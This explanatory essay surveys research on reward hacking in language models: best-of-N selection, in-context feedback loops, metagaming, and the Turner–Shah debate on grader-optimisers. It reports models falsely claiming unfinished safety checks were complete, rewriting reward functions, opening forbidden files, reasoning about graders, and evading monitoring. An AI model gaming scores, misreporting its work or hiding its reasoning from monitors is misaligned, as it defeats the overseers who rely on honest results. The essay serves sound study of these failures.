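When the generator sees only the question, best-of-16 delivers the earlier 1-in-10,000 exploit about 0.16 per cent of the time. If a prompt full of low-scoring honest attempts raises the exploit's probability to one in ten, a second round of best-of-16 has an 81 per cent chance of producing it at least once. Selection can still multiply the exploit's probability by at most 16, but 16 × 0.1 is more than 1, so this limit no longer constrains the result.

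Limiting the length of the prompt doesn't restore the protection. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) notes that a one-line instruction can change behaviour much more than a long addition. Wahi describes a commercial system in which an automatic prompt revision raised the share of explanations that passed an AI judge from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent. The revised prompt used vocabulary that the judge favoured, but the system was no more precise at finding defects.

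### A network that follows its reward after training

A model can receive a score without acting on it. Branwen uses an example from the neuroscientist Matthew Botvinick, a network that follows a moving reward, to show how a model with fixed weights can act on a score. A machine has two levers, and only the left one gives a reward. Through reinforcement learning, a simple network that receives no input learns to pull the left lever every time. If someone then fixes the weights and moves the reward to the right lever, the network keeps pulling the left one.

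The other network in the example is recurrent, so it carries information from one step to the next. It receives a record of its past rewards, and its training includes many swaps. When a new swap occurs after training, with the network's weights fixed, it pulls the wrong lever about five times and then switches to the right one.

Simple probability can explain a delay of that length. Suppose the good lever pays 80 per cent of the time and the bad one 20 per cent. A failure is then four times as likely if the levers have swapped. If the odds of a recent swap start at 1 to 1,000, they change like this:

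| Failures in a row | Odds that the levers have swapped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,000 |
| 2 | 16 to 1,000 |
| 4 | 256 to 1,000 |
| 5 | 1,024 to 1,000 |

After the fifth failure a swap is more likely than not, so changing levers becomes the better bet.

Branwen concludes that reward is this network's optimisation target, even though the algorithm that trained it contains no plan for getting reward. He adds that the network could be replaced by a one-line rule that changes levers when recent rewards are too low. A very simple mechanism can therefore follow a reward. But this network learned to do so in a world where the levers kept swapping, and we can't tell from this example whether language models have learned anything similar.

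### The first experiments with language models

Pan, Jones and colleagues (2024) named this problem in *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*. In-context reward hacking happens when a model in use optimises an objective, possibly an unstated one, and causes harmful side effects in the process. In their example, an agent meant to increase engagement on Twitter reads its earlier tweets and makes them more controversial, which increases both engagement and toxicity.

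They distinguish output refinement, in which the model keeps rewriting an output such as a tweet, from policy refinement, in which it changes how it goes about the task. For instance, an agent whose payment fails for lack of funds might take the money from an account it has no permission to use.

According to the slides for the talk *Feedback Loops with LLMs Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, both effects grew with more rounds of feedback. Neither better prompts nor larger models solved the problem. The slides recommend testing models over more rounds, because a test that uses each question only once can't detect an effect that builds up.

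In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), a language model repeatedly revised essays using feedback from an AI judge, and people scored the essays too. With GPT-3.5, the judge agreed fairly well with people about the original essays but rated the revised ones much higher than people did. The gap was smaller with GPT-4. The gap was also more likely to appear when the writer and the judge saw the same conversation history, which mattered more than the history's length.

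### Reflecting on a low score

Also in 2024, *Honesty to Subterfuge*, by McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, tested what happens when a model is shown that its reward is low, has to reflect on how to improve, and then tries again in the same conversation. The study used four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o1-preview and o1-mini) and five tasks taken, with small changes, from Anthropic's *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*.

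| Task | What earned a high reward |
|---|---|
| Answer a philosophy question | Agreeing with the user's stated view |
| Rate deliberately bad poems | Giving at least 3 out of 5 |
| Confirm a safety checklist that warns against misreporting | Claiming that unfinished checks were complete |
| Confirm the same checklist without the warning | The same false claim |
| Report how much training has taken place | Rewriting the function that calculates the reward |

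Without reflection, GPT-4o-mini never cheated in about 10,000 attempts at the checklist that had no warning, and GPT-4o cheated in 2 of 1,024. With reflection, GPT-4o-mini cheated in 2 per cent of conversations, and the other models did so in up to 97 per cent.

Extra attempts alone can't explain the result for GPT-4o-mini. If its true rate of cheating without reflection had been as high as 3 in 10,000 attempts, the researchers would probably have seen at least one case. Even at that rate, the model would need about 67 independent attempts to have a 2 per cent chance of cheating, but the conversations whose length the researchers report had five or ten.

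Reflection alone never led GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini to rewrite the reward function. GPT-4o-mini did so only after McKee-Reid and colleagues changed its weights by fine-tuning it on successful cheating from the earlier tasks.

The tasks put the models under unusual pressure. An honest report on the checklist earned −1, and the software kept prompting the model to improve until it cheated or ran out of attempts. The comparison also introduced the reward, the request to reflect and the extra attempts together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

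### Does the number itself matter?

Later experiments have tried to isolate the effect of the score, with conflicting results. *Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4.1 mainly on a puzzle that asks for a calculation that makes 24 from four given numbers. After each attempt, the next prompt included all the earlier attempts and their rewards, which GPT-4.1 itself had assigned by rating how promising each step looked. In the main version, the prompts alternated between asking for something new and asking for an answer that built on the best attempts so far.

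After 50 attempts per puzzle, this method had solved 90 per cent, compared with 49 per cent for best-of-N. The best-of-N system used a perfect checker, so it would have found any correct answer among its samples. The extra solutions must have come from changing what the generator was likely to write. When Song and colleagues left out the rewards and asked only for new answers, the results were much worse.

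In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They gave a small model, Qwen-3.5-9B, its earlier attempts at programming and simulated science tasks. Some prompts included the true scores, while others included reversed scores, random scores or none. In every case the model did better than with fresh sampling, and reversing the scores made little difference.

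They also tested six models on 60 programming problems each, keeping the earlier attempts the same and changing only the scores. The true scores helped more than both the random and the reversed scores in only 14 of the 360 model-problem pairs. This measure misses some possible effects, because a problem that a model solves equally well with any scores counts as one where the scores don't matter.

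The attempts themselves had a larger effect. When the prompt contained only the problem, 16.3 per cent of Qwen's programs matched one of ten earlier attempts. Adding those attempts to the prompt, without scores, raised this to 34.3 per cent. The model became more likely to repeat even the worst attempt, and showing its low score only partly reversed the increase. Telling the model not to repeat itself hardly helped. Moving the best attempt to the end of the list raised how often the model repeated it from 3.0 to 13.2 per cent.

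This kind of imitation can spread an exploit even if the generator doesn't use the scores. Suppose a selector puts only the highest-scoring programs into the next prompt, and one of them exploits the scorer. A generator that imitates the programs in its prompt will write more programs with the exploit, and the selector will put those into later prompts. Only the selector uses the score, much as in Ringer's comparison with dog breeding.

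Both papers may be right about the models they tested. Kwon and colleagues used small and medium-sized models and showed them raw attempts without asking for written reflection. When they replaced the raw attempts with a written summary of what had gone wrong, the extra copying disappeared. A stronger model that reflects on its scores, like the ones McKee-Reid and colleagues tested, might use the scores much more.

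### Wrong feedback and newer models

A model may also take a bad score as evidence that it has misunderstood the task. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *COBALT* by swapping the expected answers of two programming tests. If a program should square a number, the altered tests might expect 9 for an input of 2 and 4 for an input of 3. A correct program fails both tests, and the software reports one failed test to the model after each attempt.

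On 184 problems altered in this way, all six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, ended with fewer correct programs than they started with. GPT-5 tended to switch back and forth with the latest feedback, while Claude's mistakes accumulated. For most models, the most common error was to reinterpret the problem so that the wrong tests made sense. Writing the expected answers directly into the program was relatively rare.

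Chen and colleagues call all of this in-context reward hacking, but some of it looks more like misplaced trust in the tests. Failed tests usually mean that a program is wrong, and a conscientious programmer might make the same changes. Training can strengthen or weaken this trust. Reinforcement learning on ordinary coding tasks raised the number of such errors from 229 to 855 for one small model. Adding examples with wrong feedback to the training reduced it to 85.

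Other tests of newer models give less reason to hope that scale will solve the problem. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents difficult assignments with hidden opportunities to cheat. On matched tasks, newer models such as GPT-6 Astra found more of these opportunities than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did, and took more of the ones they found. Average cheating scores among nine recent agents ranged from 11 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78 per cent for Grok 4.7, so scale isn't the only influence.

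In one *CheatBench* assignment, Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein, and a checking tool rejected its first seven designs. The model then searched for a colleague's designs, wrote that it shouldn't look at them, and opened the file in its next action. The rejections may have prompted this, but *CheatBench* wasn't designed to compare agents that receive rejections with agents that don't.

Prompting helps more than Pan and colleagues' talk suggested, but it isn't a complete solution. Phan and colleagues found that reminders such as "Don't cheat!" could greatly reduce cheating, although one reminder raised the rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) told models not to use the particular exploit available in each task. This reduced exploitation in every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose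 rate was already low, but didn't eliminate it. A developer would also need to know the exploit in advance to write such specific instructions.

### Pursuing the score or following an instruction

A model that raises its score may only be following its prompt. McKee-Reid and colleagues told their models to reflect on how to improve a low reward, and *CheatBench* includes a geography task with instructions to finish with the highest score possible. If the model is only following instructions, a developer can fix the problem by changing them, but a model that pursues scores regardless of its prompt may also look for a scorer nobody has mentioned.

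Some evidence is hard to explain as models following instructions. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues asked models to act as customer service agents and end every conversation with a link where the customer could rate them. They counted a model as gaming if it broke this instruction more often with angry customers. Every frontier model they tested sometimes gamed in most of their eight settings, though not necessarily in this one. In the earlier random odd number example, the model also went against the user's request to suit a supposed grader. But neither test returned scores for the model's earlier attempts, so they don't show how much that feedback adds to gaming.

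An experiment could distinguish between the explanations by making the score conflict with a clear request. A user might ask for a Python program that uses ordinary loops, while the software gives higher scores to list comprehensions, a more compact equivalent. Half the prompts would ask the model to raise the score, and half would tell it to ignore the score. Midway through, the software would reverse the scoring without notice.

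| What mainly drives the model | Prompt asks for a higher score | Prompt says to ignore the score |
|---|---|---|
| Pursuit of the score | Changes style to suit the score, and changes again after the reversal | Does the same |
| Obedience to the prompt | Changes style to suit the score, and changes again after the reversal | Keeps using loops |
| Imitation of earlier attempts | Repeats the styles already in the prompt, whatever their scores | Does the same |

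Because the user has already asked for loops, the score gives the model no reason to think the user wants something else. Still, Højmark and colleagues warn that models may distrust claims in a prompt, so this kind of experiment can sometimes detect reward-seeking but can't measure it reliably.

They avoid this with the two-copy training that they also used to test o3's honesty. In a version about coding style, the first copy learns that graders prefer comprehensions and users prefer loops, and the second learns the reverse. They then calculate:

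grader gap = share of comprehensions from the first copy − share from the second

If the first copy uses comprehensions 80 per cent of the time and the second 30 per cent, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. On coding style too, o3 often followed the grader against the wishes of users or developers. Returning scores to two such copies would show whether live feedback strengthens this tendency. The measure can't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that values it as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals.

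A generator that is shown its scores can learn by trial and error, as Cohen's imagined agent does with its piece of paper, but the scores don't give it access to the scorer. If the scorer only reads the generator's text, the generator can learn which answers get higher scores than they deserve. If the generator can also edit files, it can learn whether changing one raises the score.

The scores are also evidence to a model that it is being graded, which may greatly affect how some models behave. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026) describes a model that Anthropic deliberately trained in 80 environments with known exploits. In simulated tests, the model tampered with its reward and tried to evade monitoring, but it behaved well where there was no clear grader. Such a model might seem safe when answering ordinary questions but misbehave once a loop starts returning its scores.

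## Whether the generator was shaped by the scorer beforehand

In best-of-N sampling, the generator receives nothing from the scorer while it works, but earlier training may have adapted it to that scorer. A developer might train a generator against a reward model and then use the same reward model to choose among its answers. DeepSeek did something close to this when it used one verifier first to supply reward and later to rank finished proofs. The amplification limit depends on how often the generator writes answers that fool the scorer, and earlier training can raise or lower that rate.

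### Turner's grader-optimisers

Turner doubts that training usually produces models that pursue reward, but he thinks some designs would produce a model whose main aim is to get a high evaluation from some grader. He calls such a model a *grader-optimiser*.

Turner's essay *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading* (2022) describes a mother who wants her son to do well at school. She could make him care about working hard or about how she would rate his plans. If he cares about her ratings, he gains from her mistakes. For example, if she finds the gym teacher attractive and so overrates any plan that involves the teacher, her son has a reason to spend more time near the gym. The cleverer he gets, the more of these mistakes he can find. A son who cares about working hard has no reason to look for them, because a plan that only looks like hard work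 doesn't give him what he cares about.

The second child can imagine his mother's reaction and search for plans that she would overrate, without tampering with her.

Turner accepts some uses of a grader. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend a day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is using an internal grader, but by Turner's account he is a grader-optimiser only if his sole goal is to find the highest-rated plan. Best-of-5 sampling resembles this harmless case more closely than best-of-10,000 does because, according to Turner, choosing the top-rated option from a larger set selects more strongly for the grader's errors.

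### The argument over a planning loop

The same essay includes rough code for a planner that is supposed to avoid the problem. It wants to produce diamonds, and it is meant to work like this:

1. The planner starts with an empty plan, predicts what would happen, and has an internal evaluator rate the outcome by its diamonds.
2. A generative model proposes five changes to the plan.
3. The planner predicts the outcome of each changed plan and keeps the first one that the evaluator rates above the current plan.
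4. It repeats the second and third steps until it finds no further improvement, then carries out the plan.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, asked Turner why this loop wasn't a grader-optimiser, since its only purpose seemed to be finding plans that the evaluator rated highly. One could ask the same about best-of-N, which also generates proposals and keeps those a scorer rates highly.

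Shah offered two possible answers, the first being that in a true grader-optimiser the grader is "complicit". Suppose the planner considers studying its own evaluator for weaknesses. An evaluator that counts diamonds would reject this plan because it makes no diamonds, but one that predicts *what the diamond-counter would output* would approve it. Shah's second answer was that a grader-optimiser's planner models the grader and thinks about how to fool it. But Turner expects sensible agents to protect their own evaluators from misleading inputs, and an agent can't do that without modelling its evaluators.

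Turner tried several definitions of a grader-optimiser and admitted that none was good enough. In the first, a grader-optimiser decides mainly by the output of some evaluating part and tries to maximise that output. This covers best-of-N, but it also seems to cover Turner's own planner. In another, a grader-optimiser plans around what the grader would output, instead of just using the grader to mark plans up or down. This excludes Turner's planner, but it also excludes best-of-N, because a selector compares scores without predicting them.

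Turner also compared his planner to gradient descent, the standard way to adjust a network's weights. Each step lowers the network's error a little, but the procedure doesn't reliably find the lowest error possible. For example, a small language model can reach a lower error by imitating a larger model than by training directly on the same kind of text. Turner argued that making repeated small improvements is very different from searching for the highest rating anywhere. Shah thought the comparison was fair but didn't see how it changed any conclusion about safety.

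### Where the proposals come from

Shah had also asked what would turn the planner into a grader-optimiser. Turner first said that replacing the evaluator would be enough. Shah pointed out that the rest of the planner would then be identical, so its search couldn't be any more adversarial to the evaluator than before. Turner later corrected himself, saying that the generative model would have to change too.

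He reasoned that past reinforcement shapes what a generator proposes. A vegan activist and a businessman, for example, think of different plans as well as judging plans differently. A generator reinforced for getting high scores from a grader would have learned tricks that work on that grader, and it might readily propose studying the grader's code. A generator reinforced for making diamonds would mostly propose ways to make diamonds. It might occasionally propose a plan that fooled its evaluator, but only by accident.

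This difference can matter more than the search itself. Suppose the loop examines 200 proposals, and the evaluator greatly overrates one kind of plan. If the generator proposes such a plan once in 1,000 attempts, the loop has an 18 per cent chance of examining at least one. If earlier training has raised the rate to one in 20, the same loop with the same evaluator has a chance of over 99.99 per cent.

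Shah agreed that different reinforcement produces different proposals. But he replied that anyone who claims one kind of agent is safer must then explain how its training history came about, and that Turner had mostly discussed what the finished agents wanted. Shah asked why the mother wouldn't end up with an "almost-value-child" who loves difficult challenges and enrols in harder and harder courses while his grades fall. A trainer who wants diamonds might likewise mistakenly reward a plan that produces pictures of diamonds.

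Shah also doubted that good values would stop a search from exploiting an evaluator's weaknesses. In his example, an AI that really wants diamonds finds a cheaper process that leaves some impurities, so it has to decide how impure a diamond can be before it stops being one. Each further saving tests the limits of its concept of a diamond, even though the AI isn't trying to fool itself. Turner responds to worries like this by arguing that a reflective agent would foresee the mistake and avoid such plans.

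The best-of-N selector has no such safeguard, whatever the generator's values. However, Shah's rejoinder makes the question about output selection easier to study, because a developer's records should show which scorers supplied the generator's rewards, while nobody can yet read the generator's aims directly. Developers can also replace the scorer without changing the generator, so the two are easier to separate than in the agents Turner had in mind.

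### Training a generator for best-of-N

Developers can now train a generator for the selector that will later choose among its answers. Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models*, do this by changing the training objective. The verifier's score, r, usually comes from a model trained to predict the true reward, R, such as whether an answer is correct.

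- **Ordinary training** maximises the average R of a single answer.
- **Best-of-N-aware training** maximises the average R of whichever answer has the highest r among N.

The second objective favours variety. Suppose one method solves 60 per cent of a set of problems, another solves the remaining 40 per cent, and the generator can't tell which method a problem needs. With one attempt, the generator should always use the first method, which solves 60 per cent. With two attempts and a perfect verifier, choosing a method at random each time solves 75 per cent of the problems, and with 32 attempts it solves almost all of them.

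It also shifts effort towards hard problems. If the generator fails on a problem with probability f and the verifier is perfect, then:

chance that best-of-N succeeds = 1 − f^N

If each attempt independently fails with probability f, reducing f by a tiny amount raises the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds by N × f^(N−1) times that amount. For N = 32, this multiplier is about 12 when f is 0.97 and practically zero when f is 0.5, because 32 attempts already solve the easier problem almost every time.

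When the verifier is imperfect, training can also teach the generator to avoid answers that the verifier overrates. If the selector returns such an answer, R is low, so training makes the generator less likely to write others like it. This protection depends on R coming from somewhere other than the verifier, because if the verifier's score also served as R, training would reinforce these answers.

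Chow and colleagues tested these ideas on Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google. The table shows its results on MATH and on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MATH: the verifier picks a correct answer from 32 | 26.8% | 30.8% |
| MATH: at least one of 32 answers is correct | 60.0% | 67.0% |
| HumanEval: at least one of 16 programs is correct | 61.6% | 67.1% |

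The first gain came from training with the learned verifier as the selector and true correctness as the reward. The other two came from variants that used true correctness as both selector and reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded single answers, lowered the HumanEval figure to 59.8 per cent. On MATH, ordinary training with the verifier's score as the reward also did badly, probably because the model learned to exploit the verifier.

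Training with the learned verifier hardly changed how often at least one of the 32 answers was correct, but it raised the accuracy of a single answer from 22 to 26 per cent, so part of the improvement did not come from selection. The researchers also found it critical to train with the same verifier they would later use. Variants that selected by true correctness during training gained much less when the learned verifier made the final choice. This suggests that the generator had partly adapted to that verifier, in this case to the user's benefit.

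### Changing the reward to suit the selector

*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar goal by transforming the reward. The aim is for the trained model to beat the original when both use the same selection method, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. The paper proves that ordinary penalised training can achieve this with a suitably transformed reward.

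Their practical version has three steps. First, they calibrate the reward by replacing each score with its rank u, from 0 to 1, among the original model's answers. They estimate this rank from 100 samples per prompt. Second, they transform the rank, using e^(10u) for best-of-4, so that moving from rank 0.9 to 1.0 is worth about 55 times as much as moving from 0.5 to 0.6. Third, they train the model on the transformed reward. The steep curve makes sense because the selector discards mediocre answers, so the model gains little by improving them.

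The method can also prepare a model for an attacker who repeats a harmful request and keeps the worst reply. This version reverses the curve so that the lowest-ranked answers matter most.

In tests with Google's PaLM 2 models, this training beat the best existing methods under best-of-4 by up to 3 per cent for helpful dialogue and 8 per cent for summaries. It gained up to 5 per cent against the repeated attacker. A larger reward model scored the results, and its scores matched human preferences only about 77 per cent of the time, so some of the gain could reflect that model's biases.

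*InfAlign* uses the reward model both to select answers and to reward them during training, unlike Chow and colleagues' main method. Balashankar and colleagues found that calibrating the scores reduced reward hacking. But calibration preserves the order of the scores, so an answer that the reward model wrongly ranks first still ranks first. The best-of-N curve also gives the most weight to the top ranks.

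Both papers show that selection during training can affect the weights. Chow and colleagues' model, for example, performed better at every number of samples from 1 to 32. Neither paper shows that a generator learned to aim at a high score.

### Reasoning about graders during training

A generator might go beyond learned habits and reason about whoever will judge its output. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya, calls this *metagaming*. The term covers any reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario in the prompt, whether or not that reasoning is correct. For example, a model given an impossible coding task might consider whether hidden tests will run after it submits its work.

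Schoen and Nitishinskaya examined copies of o3 from successive points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In alignment tests, the share of runs in which the model wrote that its alignment was being tested rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. Metagaming more broadly also increased, both in alignment tests and in difficult engineering tasks. This increase also appeared in a test where the length of the reasoning stayed roughly constant, so longer reasoning doesn't explain it. The model also began to search its files for a grader it assumed was there.

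*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports that o3's reasoning seemed to be more about the grader or the reward than about whether a scenario was real. The researchers had first supposed that o3 was trying to work out whether the scenario was real, but it often recognised a test correctly, kept reasoning at length and then chose the misaligned action anyway.

Other evidence links this tendency to what the training rewards. Højmark and colleagues applied their two-copy measure to a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to exploit its rewards. In a test of coding style, the gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A second model, Kimi K2.5, changed much less after similar training, so training a model to exploit rewards doesn't always produce a strong general tendency to favour graders.

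Safety training had mixed effects on o3. For three artificial scenarios, the table compares how often metagaming appeared in the late copy that had no safety training and in the version OpenAI released.

| Scenario | Late copy | Released o3 |
|---|---|---|
| The model has an impossible coding task and may falsely claim success | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| The model may falsify records to avoid a penalty | 54.9% | 2.7% |
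| The model learns that a high test score would block its deployment | 23.5% | 54.5% |

In the second scenario, misaligned actions also fell, from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model stopped thinking about oversight or merely stopped writing about it.

### Reasoning about graders in real use

The released model's results above come from tests. In samples of real traffic, Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed written metagaming in only about 0.01 per cent of conversations from OpenAI's internal use of its coding agent, Codex, and about 0.03 per cent of the assistant's turns in ChatGPT. The figures come from different models and count different things, so they don't show which product has more metagaming.

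Monitors that examine a model's internal activity can detect awareness of being graded that the model doesn't write down. Digital Applied (2026) summarises figures from Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two configurations of one model. In coding environments with a high risk of grader exploitation, about 24 per cent of training episodes showed this awareness, which the model almost never put in writing, and 6 per cent involved active exploitation. In real deployment, the figure for awareness was about 3 per cent. The awareness reportedly affected how the model presented its work, for example by adding caveats, but not the code itself.

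The fall from 24 to 3 per cent is encouraging, but the 24 per cent comes from environments with an unusually high risk. Real use includes many ordinary tasks that give a model little reason to think about grading. The 3 per cent is also about 100 times the rate of written metagaming in ChatGPT. Different models and definitions could account for some of that difference, but a method that only reads written reasoning will miss anything the model doesn't write.

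This problem may be getting worse. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor and is less likely to reveal incriminating information there. The card also separates metagaming from *oversight gaming*, in which the model acts on its thoughts about grading in a way that undermines the intended meaning of a test result. A model can think about a grader and still do what the user wants. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5's internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use, but that awareness of being tested had so far affected its behaviour only modestly.

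The figures from real use show that released models sometimes reason about graders, but none of them isolates systems that choose among several outputs. They therefore don't show how often a generator in a best-of-N product tailors its output to the scorer that will judge it. A model could also reason about a grader that doesn't exist, or wrongly predict what the real one prefers.

### The same selector with different generators

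A generator that has never trained against its scorer should exploit it mostly by accident, because it has had no chance to learn which errors that scorer misses. But it may have trained against a similar scorer. Two reward models trained on the same human judgements might both overrate long answers, so a generator that learned to write long answers from one could also get inflated scores from the other.

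Training a generator against its scorer may make it write exploits more often, or less often if the reward came from an independent check of correctness. A developer can measure the change by sampling many answers before and after training and having an independent judge check the ones the scorer ranks highest.

That measurement can't distinguish a learned habit from an aim to please graders. To tell them apart, the developer could repeat the overnight replacement test, but this time give the generator convincing information about what the new scorer rewards, perhaps by training it on documents as Højmark and colleagues did.

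| Generator | Likely proposals after the replacement |
|---|---|
| Never trained against either scorer | Much the same answers and accidental errors as before |
| Learned habits from the old scorer | The old tricks, even where they no longer earn high scores |
| Aims to please whichever grader it expects | New answers that suit the new scorer |

Replacing the scorer would therefore protect users mainly from tricks the generator has learned. It might also reduce accuracy somewhat, since Chow and colleagues' generator did best with the verifier it had trained with.
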